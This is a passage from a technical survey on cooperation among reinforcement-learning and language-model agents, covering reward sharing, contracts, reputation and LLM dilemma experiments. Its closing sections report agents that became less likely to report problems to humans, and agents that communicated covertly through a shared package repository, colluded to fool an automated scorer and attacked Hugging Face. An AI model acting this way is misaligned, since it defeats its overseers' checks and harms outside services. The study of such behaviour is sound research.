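Cooperating with a cooperator is better if v ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), and cooperating with a defector is better if v ≥ (P − S)/(T − P). In the donation game, both thresholds are c/b. An agent with v above c/b therefore cooperates with everyone and loses c every time it meets a partner that always defects.

If fear is stronger than greed, an altruistic agent can be more selective about when it cooperates. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the thresholds are 1/3 and 1. An agent with v = 0.5 cooperates only if it thinks its partner is at least 2/3 likely to cooperate. This makes it harder to exploit, but two such agents can both defect because each expects the other to. Hashidate shows that cooperation and defection can both be equilibria in such games, even when the players have the same correct beliefs about how altruistic others tend to be. Changing the rewards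 may therefore not be enough if the agents don't trust each other to cooperate.

Exploitation is a more serious problem in some games than in others. In a Stag Hunt, an altruistic partner gives a selfish agent no reason to defect. Jaques and colleagues cite work by Peysakhovich and Lerer showing that even one agent that values others' rewards can help its group considerably. In games with greed, an altruistic agent needs some way to respond to defectors, such as the fines in Harvest or the Reciprocator's retaliation.

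One could also fairly object that these agents are no longer self-interested. If every agent receives an intrinsic reward for being fair or generous, the designer has replaced the dilemma with an easier game. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that their reward encourages an agent to influence its partner rather than to cooperate for its own sake. Their results are a stronger reply. The table shows the reward per round that a naive learner and a Reciprocator received in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2.

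| Partner | Naive learner earns | Reciprocator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | −1.52 | −1.05 |
| M-FOS | −1.88 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator did at least as well against every partner. A designer who cares only about the game's rewards therefore has a selfish reason to give an agent this intrinsic reward. M-FOS still scored slightly higher than the Reciprocator when they played each other, with −0.98. There is no comparable evidence for guilt or general altruism, either of which may help a group while lowering the return of the agent that has it.

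### When a designer controls the rewards

A company that trains all the robots in its own warehouse can set every robot's reward. It doesn't have to worry about selfish outsiders, and it may not mind if some robots do all the unrewarded work. Rewarding each robot with the group's total is a reasonable starting point. If some robots learn to do too little work, the company can add individual rewards or a measure of each robot's contribution. If each agent works for a different user, the designer also needs to limit inequality and check what the worst-off agent receives.

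Controlling the rewards matters most during training, because an agent with a fixed policy keeps the behaviour it learned with its training partners, even if it later meets agents that exploit it. A designer who expects it to meet such agents should include selfish partners in training, as in the mixed groups of the previous section.

When agents belong to different owners, each owner can change only its own agent's reward. A car manufacturer could train its cars to give way generously at junctions, but if other manufacturers do not, its customers will arrive later. Giving way only to cars that have themselves given way avoids some of that delay, if the manufacturer's cars can tell which those are. In a large group, though, one agent that cooperates conditionally may have too little influence to change what the others learn. The owners would then need a way to make cooperation worthwhile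 for one another's agents.

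## Payments, contracts and reputations

A car manufacturer cannot retrain its rivals' cars, but it can pay its rivals when their cars cooperate. If a rival's cars give way at a junction and the manufacturer's passengers arrive sooner, the manufacturer can give the rival part of the gain. The rival's cars then have a reason to give way even if they are entirely self-interested. Agents can make such payments by sharing all their rewards, by rewarding particular acts, or by signing a contract. They can also encourage cooperation without payments if they keep track of reputations and treat known defectors worse.

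### How much reward agents have to share

Suppose all agents commit, before a game starts, to keeping a share s of whatever they earn and dividing the rest equally among the others. If s is small enough, each agent does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2024) calls the largest s for which this holds the game's symmetrical *self-interest level*, s*. A high level means agents need to share only a little.

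In the donation game, an agent that cooperates loses c, but because it shares its losses as well as its gains, it bears only sc. The other agent gains b and passes on (1 − s)b. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

(1 − s)b ≥ sc, which means s ≤ b/(b + c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, each agent may keep at most 75 per cent of its reward. If each keeps 70 per cent, an agent that cooperates loses 0.7 of its own reward but gains 0.9 from its share of the other's. When both cooperate, each earns 2, pays 0.6 and receives 0.6, so each still ends up with 2.

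The discount factor does not appear in this condition because the benefit comes back in the same round. Agents that share enough will cooperate even in a round they know is the last, which reciprocity alone cannot achieve.

The self-interest level falls as the group grows if each agent's cooperation produces a fixed total benefit B for the others. In a group of n, a cooperating agent gets back only (1 − s)B/(n − 1), so the level is B/(B + (n − 1)c). With B = 3 and c = 1, it is 60 per cent for three agents, 33 per cent for seven and 3 per cent for 100. If cooperation instead gives each of the others a benefit b, the level is b/(b + c) for any group size.

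Agents can often keep more of their rewards by paying only those who affect them. Willis and colleagues consider three agents in a ring, where each one's cooperation costs it 1 and gives 3 to the next agent. If each agent splits its payments equally between the other two, it can keep 60 per cent of its reward. If it pays only the agent that can help it, it can keep 75 per cent.

The selfishness level, a related measure with a lower standard, is how much agents must care about the group's total reward before mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows that it is zero for every Stag Hunt, since cooperating with a cooperator is already the best choice there. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, making cooperation the best reply to a defector too, so that agents don't have to trust each other,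 would still require them to share a third of their rewards.

Sharing can still fail with impatient agents when the damage comes later. In the earlier example of five agents in a field, picking an apple now is worth 1 but leaves the group with four fewer apples 20 steps later. With sharing, the picker keeps only a fraction s of the apple. Its part of the later loss remains 0.8 apples, because it now also loses its share of what the others would have picked. It holds back if s is below 0.8γ²⁰, which is 0.65 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 0.10, less than the 0.20 that each agent keeps under an equal split, so sharing fails just as the group reward did.

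### Estimating the self-interest level in Harvest and Clean Up

Nobody can read b and c from a game like Harvest, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents in their later study, which added learners to Harvest one at a time. They started with the seven selfish agents this process had produced, which stripped the field. They then lowered s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step, and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. The estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding because the sharing has to move the group out of a bad equilibrium.

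| Share kept (s) | Total reward, Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At a level of 0.29, each agent keeps 29 per cent of its apples and gives about 12 per cent to each of the six others. It therefore values its own apple about 2.5 times as much as another agent's.

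The difference between the two games is uncertain. In Clean Up, comparing the result at s = 0.29 with the best result gave a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate. Agents that had trained alone before joining a group with sharing also learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s, but more slowly, so the estimates are cautious.

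Sharing also let agents specialise. In a recording of one Clean Up group after training, one agent only cleaned the river, and its reward came from its share of the apples the others picked. At s = 0.25, a cleaner supported by six equally productive pickers would receive six-sevenths as much as each picker, a far better deal than cleaners got in some of the altruistic groups described earlier.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, green ones reward all five agents, and eating either colour makes more of it grow. Agents trained from scratch ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. Willis and colleagues found that even a purely selfish agent does better by eating green ones, because the other agents later eat the extra green mushrooms that grow. The agents' apparent selfishness was a failure to learn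 this delayed effect, a problem of temporal credit assignment that can persist when agents share rewards. They learned the effect only when training started with one agent and gradually added more.

### Gifts and learned payments

Sharing gives other agents reward whether or not they cooperate. *Gifting* adds a "give reward" action to the game, so an agent can choose when to give. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In the zero-sum version, an agent loses whatever reward it gives. In the budget version, each agent can give away a fixed amount per episode without losing any of its own reward. Budgets make agents more willing to experiment, but outside a simulation somebody has to fund them.

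The main weakness of gifts is that they are voluntary. Once the other agent has cooperated, a selfish agent earns more by keeping its reward, so the option to give changes nothing if gifts come out of the giver's own reward and the agents meet only once. A gift may still change what the recipient learns. But the giver gives up reward immediately and benefits only after the recipient's policy has changed, possibly many episodes later, and a naive learner does not take that later benefit into account.

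*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) solves this problem with a method called LIO, which resembles LOLA with payments. Each agent has an ordinary policy and also an incentive function, a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the others' actions and outputs a reward for each of them. Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2. Agent 2 learns from the game's rewards and the payments together:

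θ₂′ = θ₂ + δ · ∇₂(V₂ + payments received)

Agent 1 then adjusts its incentive function to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂′), its own return from the game after agent 2 has learned, rather than trying out payments as actions and judging them by their immediate effect.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose agent 1 pays p whenever agent 2 cooperates. Each extra unit of cooperation changes agent 2's reward by p − 1, so agent 2 learns to cooperate more if p is above 1. Agent 1 gains 3 − p, so any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both better off. In the experiments, LIO agents did much better than ordinary learners and opponent-shaping agents, often by finding a nearly optimal division of labour.

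The method requires the payer to see the other agents' actions and predict how they will learn from a payment. Payments can also stop working when the game changes. If all the rewards in the example double, cooperating reduces agent 2's reward by 2 instead of 1, and a payment of 1.5 no longer makes up for it. A fixed *share* of rewards would still work, because the self-interest level does not depend on the scale. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) states that most methods in which agents reward each other are sensitive to the game's rewards, and proposes reciprocal exchanges between pairs of nearby agents instead.

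### Binding contracts

A contract prevents agents from withholding payments they agreed to make. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game begins, and the others accept or reject it. The contract states how much reward each agent pays or receives for each combination of state and actions, and the payments sum to zero. If everyone accepts, the transfers happen automatically during the game. Otherwise, the agents play without a contract.

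In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a contract could require any agent that defects to pay the other 1.5. The table shows the row agent's payoffs under this contract.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 1.5 | 0 |

Cooperating is now the best choice in both columns, as it is for any payment above c. If both agents cooperate, nobody ever pays.

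*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, proves as its main theorem that with contracts, all subgame-perfect equilibria are socially optimal, provided the agents can observe the game fully and the set of possible contracts is rich enough. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every agent's plan remains its best choice from every point in the game, so no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out. The result is much stronger than the folk theorem, under which both good and bad equilibria exist.

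The proposer's self-interest produces this result. Without a contract, both agents in the example defect and earn 0, but if they cooperate they earn 4 in total. The proposer can offer a contract that penalises defection and requires the other agent to pay the proposer 2 per round. The other agent then gets 0, no less than without the contract, and the proposer gets 4. Since the proposer keeps everything above what the others could get by refusing, it does best by making the total as large as possible.

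By the same argument, the proposer takes the whole gain. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) warns that when the proposer considers only its own benefit, the other side either accepts exploitative terms or refuses, in which case nothing improves. A designer can avoid this by allowing only fair contracts, letting agents take turns proposing, or having a neutral party write the terms. The first two change the conditions of the theorem, so they may reduce efficiency somewhat.

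In experiments with one-move dilemmas and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, standard learning algorithms found socially optimal policies once the agents could sign contracts. The agents chose from a limited set of contracts because a complete contract would be impractical. It would need a payment for every joint action in every state, and five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions per state. A practical contract for Cleanup might set only a price per piece of waste cleared, which the other agents pay in equal parts.

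Haupt and colleagues prove that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the game. But a larger set is harder to learn. An agent may propose a good contract before anyone has learned how to behave under it, earn little and never propose it again. The journal version therefore adds a training method based on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to act under many different objectives. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) instead search for the contract from outside the game. Their algorithm tests the designs predicted to be most informative, and optimizes for feasibility as well as performance.

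A contract can also make an agent face a distant consequence immediately, which sharing rewards cannot do. If picking the apple in the earlier example costs 1.10 in immediate payments, even an agent with γ = 0 will not pick it. But impatient agents have no reason to sign such a contract. To a group with γ = 0.9, the four later apples are worth only 0.49 in total, less than the one they would give up. The theorem does not solve this problem, because it defines the social optimum by the agents' own discounted returns.

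Patient agents could pay impatient ones to sign a contract. In a field of five, an agent with γ = 0.9 gains 0.90 by picking, after subtracting its own discounted loss. One agent with γ = 0.99 would pay only up to 0.65 to prevent this, but two such agents together could pay up to 1.31, which is enough to cover the 0.90.

### Who enforces the contract, and what it must observe

The theorem assumes that nobody can break the contract. This is easy to ensure in a simulation, where the program adds and subtracts the payments. Outside a simulation, the agents need some way to commit, and Willis and colleagues review several. Courts can enforce ordinary legal contracts between the companies or people behind the agents. Smart contracts are programs, usually on a blockchain, that make a payment automatically when a stated condition holds. In program games, each agent submits a program to act for it,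 and the programs can read or simulate one another before they commit.

The enforcer of an agreement must also be able to observe what the agreement depends on. To share rewards, for example, it must know what every agent earned, and an agent that keeps only 29 per cent of the reward it reports has a strong reason to underreport. The reward must also be something that agents can transfer and value equally, such as money. Passengers' saved time does not qualify unless somebody puts a price on it.

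A contract based on actions avoids measuring rewards, but it requires a reliable record of who did what. A smart contract can execute a payment without a court, but a sensor or person must still report that an agent cleaned the river. The action must also be a good proxy for the benefit. In Cleanup, waste appears by itself, so paying for each piece cleared is safe. If agents could produce waste, the same contract would pay them to dump it and clean it up again.

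### How reputation brings consequences nearer

Reputation needs no payments, because other agents punish defectors by refusing to cooperate with them. It helps most when the same two agents rarely meet. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, and an agent meets each partner only once every 20 rounds. If the agent defects and only that partner retaliates, the punishment comes 20 rounds later and is weighted by 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, which is below the c/b = 0.33 needed for cooperation. If the agent's next partner sees a record of the defection with probability q = 0.8, the punishment comes after one round and its weight is γq = 0.72, which is above the threshold.

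Three studies from 2026 examine reputation among Q-learners on a square grid, where each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In all three, an agent's score rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule to improve structured cooperation*, used scores from 0 to 100 that change by one point per round. Each agent learned from the reward

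(1 − β) · payoff/(4T) + β · score/100

where 4T is the largest payoff it can get in one round. The other payoffs were R = 1 and P = S = 0. Cooperation generally rose with β, the weight on reputation, but the learning rate and the discount factor determined how much.

With a learning rate near zero, reputation had no effect because the agents hardly learned. Cooperation was highest at a moderate learning rate and lower at higher rates, where the latest reward outweighed the accumulated reputation. Cooperation also peaked at an intermediate γ. With β = 0.6 and T = 1.05, groups of cooperators stayed small and scattered at γ = 0.6, grew large and connected at γ = 0.9, and stopped growing at γ = 1. With γ very close to 1, cooperation was low at every reputation weight.

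This is surprising, because the incentive to cooperate gets stronger as γ rises. Cooperating once instead of defecting leaves an agent's score two points higher from then on, unless the score reaches a limit. At β = 0.6, those two points are worth 0.012 per round, or 0.012/(1 − γ) in total, which is 0.03 at γ = 0.6 and 0.12 at γ = 0.9. An agent that defects against four cooperators gains only 0.019, and only once. Du and colleagues explain that the collapse happens because expectations about the distant future obscure the immediate advantage of a better reputation.

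Slow learning probably contributes to the collapse when the discount factor γ is very high. With each update, an agent that keeps repeating an action closes roughly α(1 − γ) of the remaining error in its estimate, where α is the learning rate. At α = 0.1, this is 1 per cent at γ = 0.9 but 0.01 per cent at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the estimates never settle, because each update adds more reward to an endless sum. If this explanation is right, reputation stops helping at very high γ because agents struggle to learn its benefit, and the collapse is not evidence that patient agents care less about their reputations.

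The scoring rule also has a loophole. An agent with a score of 100 drops to 99 when it defects and regains the point by cooperating once, so it can defect every second round and keep a nearly perfect reputation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, tested a rule that makes this harder. In one version, an agent with a high score loses three points for each defection and regains only one for each cooperative act. Agents with low scores gain three points each time they cooperate, so they can rebuild their reputations quickly.

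Li and colleagues also made exploration depend on reputation. At a baseline exploration rate of 2 per cent, their formula makes an agent with a score of 0 act at random 39 per cent of the time if its neighbours score 100. An agent that scores 100 among neighbours at 0 does so only 0.1 per cent of the time. Agents with bad reputations therefore often try cooperating, while those with good ones rarely defect by accident. Each of the two changes increased cooperation, and together they increased it further.

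They varied the learning rate and γ from 0.1 to 0.9. Cooperation was generally higher with a low learning rate and a high γ, but with both changes in place, cooperation stayed high across the whole range. This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, because their agents failed at values outside that range.

More weight on reputation did not always produce general cooperation. At a weight of 0.6 and T = 1.5, the grid settled into roughly a checkerboard, with about 60 per cent of agents cooperating and the defectors benefiting from their neighbours' cooperation. Li and colleagues calculate that an agent at this weight gains more in a single round by defecting if at least one neighbour cooperates. At a weight of 0.9, it gains more by cooperating whatever its neighbours do.

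Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, used reputation to decide how much an agent values its neighbours' payoffs. If the neighbours' average reputation score is w, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent learns from (1 − w) times its own average payoff plus w times theirs. Across learning rates and values of γ from 0.02 to 0.98, cooperation emerged only when the learning rate was low and γ was high.

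The outcome also depended sharply on the temptation to defect. When a cooperating agent gave up 0.42 per neighbour and each neighbour gained 1.42, everyone could end up cooperating. At 0.47 and 1.47, some runs ended in complete defection and others with about 80 per cent cooperation, depending only on the random start. The reward formula suggests why, because in the second case cooperating gives a higher reward in the current round only if w is above 0.56, and scores start at 0.5 on average. Agents in a neighbourhood that happens to rise above this threshold have a reason to keep cooperating, which raises their scores further, while agents in one that stays below it learn to defect.

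These results are weaker evidence for reputation among self-interested agents than they may seem. None of the agents could see a neighbour's score and refuse to cooperate because of it. In most of the experiments, reputation worked because the designer had put it into the reward, which makes it an intrinsic reward like guilt or fairness. In the one exception, Li and colleagues removed reputation from the reward and let it affect only exploration, and it still increased cooperation. For agents with different owners, reputation has to change how partners behave, so the quality of the record matters as much as γ.

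### Choosing between payments, contracts and reputation

| Remedy | Information | Trust | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing rewards | What every agent earned | Honest accounts and a common currency | A court, platform or program that moves the rewards |
| Gifts and LIO | The act to reward; for LIO, also how the recipient learns | The recipient must expect further gifts | None |
| Contracts | The states and actions that the contract names | Little, if the contract is truly binding | A court, platform or program that makes the payments |
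| Reputation | Past acts, linked to a lasting identity | Accurate reports from other agents | Partners that refuse to cooperate with defectors |

If one platform hosts all the agents and records their actions, contracts are usually the best choice. They can target the harmful act directly, work in a single encounter and deter even an agent that ignores the future. Sharing rewards is simpler when the harmful acts are hard to list in advance but earnings are easy to verify, as with fishing fleets that sell their catch at the same port. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits, because catch quotas leave each country with a reason to overfish.

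Gifts work well when one agent gains a lot from another's help and can see how the other responds. Both sides can stop at any time, so neither risks much, but the arrangement lasts only while the giver expects further benefits.

Reputation is the main option when no authority can move money between the agents. It requires more of the agents, which must be patient enough to care how future partners will treat them and must identify defectors reliably. Agents may also be able to escape a bad record by returning under a new name, or damage a competitor's record by spreading false reports. A platform can reduce both problems by verifying identities and recording actions itself, but it would then have much of the information it needs to enforce a contract.

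## Training and prompting language-model agents to value later payoffs

A record of past behaviour deters defection only if agents care how future partners will treat them. The designer of a Q-learner can directly set how much it values later payoffs, because the discount factor γ is part of its update rule. A language-model agent usually plays with fixed weights, so it has no such γ. An experimenter can write a discount factor into its prompt or tell it how likely another round is, but this works only if the model uses the information when it chooses. A developer who trains the model can instead choose where training episodes end, which determines how much of the future the reward covers. Anything that happens after an episode ends has no effect on the weights, as if γ dropped to zero at that point.

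In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models in four one-shot dilemmas. All six defected throughout, whether they were large or small and whether or not they reasoned before answering. Defecting is the best choice for a selfish agent that plays once, so this result is not a sign of impatience. It does suggest that when such models cooperate in a longer game, they do so because of something they expect to happen later.

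### Writing a discount factor into the prompt

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* describes a direct test using its framework, ALIGN, in which nine agents running on the same model play a donation game. When an agent donates, it loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. A donor becomes a recipient in its next turn, and no pair meets twice, so recipients cannot repay donors directly. The recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, which later donors can read. Each agent's prompt includes the discount factor and an instruction to maximise its own discounted total.

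A donor therefore gives up 1 now to protect a benefit of 5 in its next turn. That benefit is worth 0.5 at γ = 0.1, 2.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.95 at γ = 0.99. The threshold for γ is c/b = 0.2, so selfish agents should refuse to donate at γ = 0.1 and can sustain cooperation at the two higher values. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which donors cooperated, averaged over five runs. In the last column, γ was 0.99 but the prompt stated the number of rounds.

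| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | Known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 27 | 90 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 | 1 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 62 | 60 | 0 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 36 | 69 | 0 |
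| Kimi-K2 | 52 | 65 | 73 | 0 |

The reasoning models averaged 14 per cent cooperation at γ = 0.1, 70 per cent at 0.5 and 85 per cent at 0.99. The chat models averaged 50, 63 and 87 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 allows the cleanest comparison because it appears in both groups, and turning on its thinking mode removed the remaining cooperation at γ = 0.1. The grouping doesn't explain all of the variation. Kimi-K2 still donated in half of all rounds at γ = 0.1, and several averages come from runs that differed widely. For example, Qwen3-235B's average of 69 per cent has a standard error of 24 points.

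The last column shows the effect of the prompt alone, because every game actually stopped after 36 rounds. The o4-mini agents donated 98 per cent of the time when the prompt described the game as endless, but almost never when it gave the number of rounds. All four reasoning models behaved as the backward reasoning described earlier predicts, while GPT-4o mini hardly changed its behaviour.

Without public messages, all four reasoning models defected in every round even at γ = 0.99, since no later donor could learn what they had done. Cooperation also depended on the agents knowing what the messages meant. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, o4-mini agents cooperated 20 per cent of the time if the two signals were undefined, and 99 per cent of the time if everyone knew that 1 meant approval.

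*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also includes a market where sellers can save money by supplying poor goods and buyers post reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent. GPT-4o mini, which had donated almost unconditionally, supplied high quality only 13 per cent of the time even with reviews, so its generosity in the donation game did not reflect a general willingness to give up its own payoff for others. The action names may have contributed to this difference, because donors chose between "cooperate" and "defect" and sellers between "H" and "L".

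### Telling agents how likely another round is

The chance of meeting again has the same effect on a selfish agent's best choice as a discount factor, γ. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments whose games had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. These chances correspond to γ = 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger needs γ of at least 0.5, so cooperation can last in the two longer games but not in the shortest.

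Google's Gemini model became less cooperative as the game became more likely to end, as theory predicts. When the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent, its probability of cooperating after being exploited fell from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent, and its probability of cooperating again after exploiting a partner fell from 20.2 to 12.8 per cent. At 75 per cent it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance of ending rose, and always cooperated when it reached 75 per cent. Agents like OpenAI's would do well with one another, but a partner like Gemini could exploit them in every round.

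How to interpret these experiments depends on what the models are told about when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of rounds through round 15 of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt never mentioned a 15-round limit, although an earlier version of the paper had described a hidden end point with a known upper limit of 15 rounds. If the models had known that limit, selfish agents should have defected from the start, and the result would have looked like a failure of strategic reasoning. Conditional cooperation can be a sound selfish strategy in a game whose end is unknown, so the result is weak evidence of either irrationality or generosity. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) avoids the problem by stating the probability of another round in some sessions and a fixed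 number of rounds in others.

Repetition may be a fragile way to get cooperation, even when models respond to future payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with reputations, contracts and mediators, testing every combination of six models. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one gets a bonus at the other's expense. Contracts and mediators worked best, while cooperation based on repetition fell drastically when co-players varied.

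A mediator is a third party that chooses an agent's action if the agent delegates the choice to it. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating then earns the same as defecting if the partner doesn't delegate, and 2 instead of 1 if the partner does. Even an agent with γ = 0 would therefore delegate. As the previous section showed, contracts can also work when agents ignore future rewards, so the two best arrangements were the ones that don't rely on agents to look ahead.

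Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Cooperation increased under all these arrangements, which suggests that the more successful models were using them to cooperate rather than evading them. In the unmodified dilemmas, the same selection would favour defection.

### Training one model to shape another

The models in these experiments did not learn between games. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two language models against each other to see whether one could influence what the other learned. Existing shaping rules do not transfer easily to language models. LOLA requires second derivatives, M-FOS uses a separate policy to direct the playing agent, and SHAPER relies on a recurrent network's memory, which a standard language model lacks.

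The ShapeLLM method puts this memory in the prompt. Each trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five such series running in parallel. The naive learner is prompted with the rules and both players' last actions, and its weights change after every episode. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of outcomes since the trial began, such as how often both agents cooperated. The shaper's weights change only after the whole trial, to increase its total reward over all 100 rounds. The shaper can therefore learn to accept a loss in the first episode if this changes the naive learner's behaviour enough to make up for the loss in the other four.

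The count keeps the prompt short however long the trial lasts, but it discards the order of events, so a partner that has recently started to cooperate can produce the same totals as one that has recently stopped. The trial also lasts only five episodes, compared with 100 in M-FOS, so the shaper has no incentive to influence a partner that takes longer than five episodes to respond.

Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each chose its action by producing a single token. Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, earning 1 per round. A shaper paired with a naive learner steered it towards outcomes the shaper could exploit, both in this game and in Chicken and matching pennies. In a Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping helped the agents coordinate and raised their joint reward.

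The shaper maximised only its own reward in every game, so whether its partner benefited depended on the payoffs. As with M-FOS, looking further ahead made the shaper better at influencing its partner but did not make it fair. Deployed language models do not usually update their weights every 20 rounds, so this exact situation is uncommon. But a model can also adapt during a conversation to what it has read, and that kind of adaptation alone left Weis and colleagues' small sequence models open to extortion.

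### Training a whole team on one reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) removed the conflict of interest during training. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team, in which a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents share weights and communicate through a message board. The reward is the undiscounted sum of everything the team earns before a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during 200 training steps.

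For most tasks, the training algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same task. If a team does better than average, the algorithm makes every token its agents wrote more likely, whichever agent was responsible. Such a shared reward can produce lazy agents, and Zarov and colleagues penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. They did not estimate individual contributions. Even so, the teams' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent.

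Although the discount factor γ was effectively 1 within an episode, agents received no reward for work that would produce results only after the time limit. Zarov and colleagues therefore chose mainly tasks that reward partial progress, such as software projects scored by the number of tests passed.

They then tested checkpoints of the model on several dilemmas it had not trained on, to see whether a habit of working for the team would carry over.

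| Test | What supports cooperation | Result across training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods with punishment | Agents can punish those who give little | Contributions stayed at 94–97% |
| Public goods without punishment | Trust that others will give | 49% at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150, 51% at step 200 |
| Stag Hunt | Trust that enough others will join | Share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% |
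| Shared fishery | A stated sustainable quota | Requests stayed at 1.00–1.06 times the quota |

In the public goods game without punishment, agents from every checkpoint began generously, but at later checkpoints their contributions collapsed as the game went on. Nobody contributed in the final round in 71 per cent of runs from step 150 onwards, compared with 23 per cent at step 100.

In the Stag Hunt, at least six of the eight agents had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed, while choosing hare guaranteed 4 tokens. Groups succeeded in almost all rounds earlier in training, but in only about half by the end. If each agent had independently chosen stag at the final rate of 56 per cent, only about a quarter of hunts would have succeeded, so some groups probably kept hunting together while others gave up. The hunts failed because of fear rather than greed. By step 150, nearly all agents mentioned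 the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not write more about their own interests.

The fishery never collapsed. Zarov and colleagues compare it with GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language models with fixed weights managed a similar fishery. The stated quota may have done much to prevent collapse. The models that emptied the orchard in *OpenSocialJax* had no quota and had to work out a safe rate themselves.

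In another test, eight agents were trapped with a limited air supply, and two had to leave and die for the other six to survive. Agents could draw lots, but they did not have to obey the result. The average number of agents who left unnecessarily fell from 0.73 at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. But the first complete failures also occurred at step 200. In 2 of 30 runs, most of the agents chosen by lot refused to leave, nobody replaced them, and the air ran out with six or seven agents still aboard.

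Cooperation thus held where agents could enforce it or benefited from it within the episode, and weakened where it depended on trust. One plausible explanation is that teammates with a single shared reward can never gain by exploiting each other, so training gave the model no practice in deciding whom to trust. Agents also cooperated little beyond their own team. When they could allocate tokens to themselves, to their own team, against a rival team or to a pool that benefited everyone, the common pool never received more than 1 per cent. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on individual rewards, so some of these changes may come from reinforcement learning in general. They also found that agents became persistently less likely to report problems to humans in two of three oversight tests.

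### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which agents, each working alone, had to exploit known weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared package repository. Many had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

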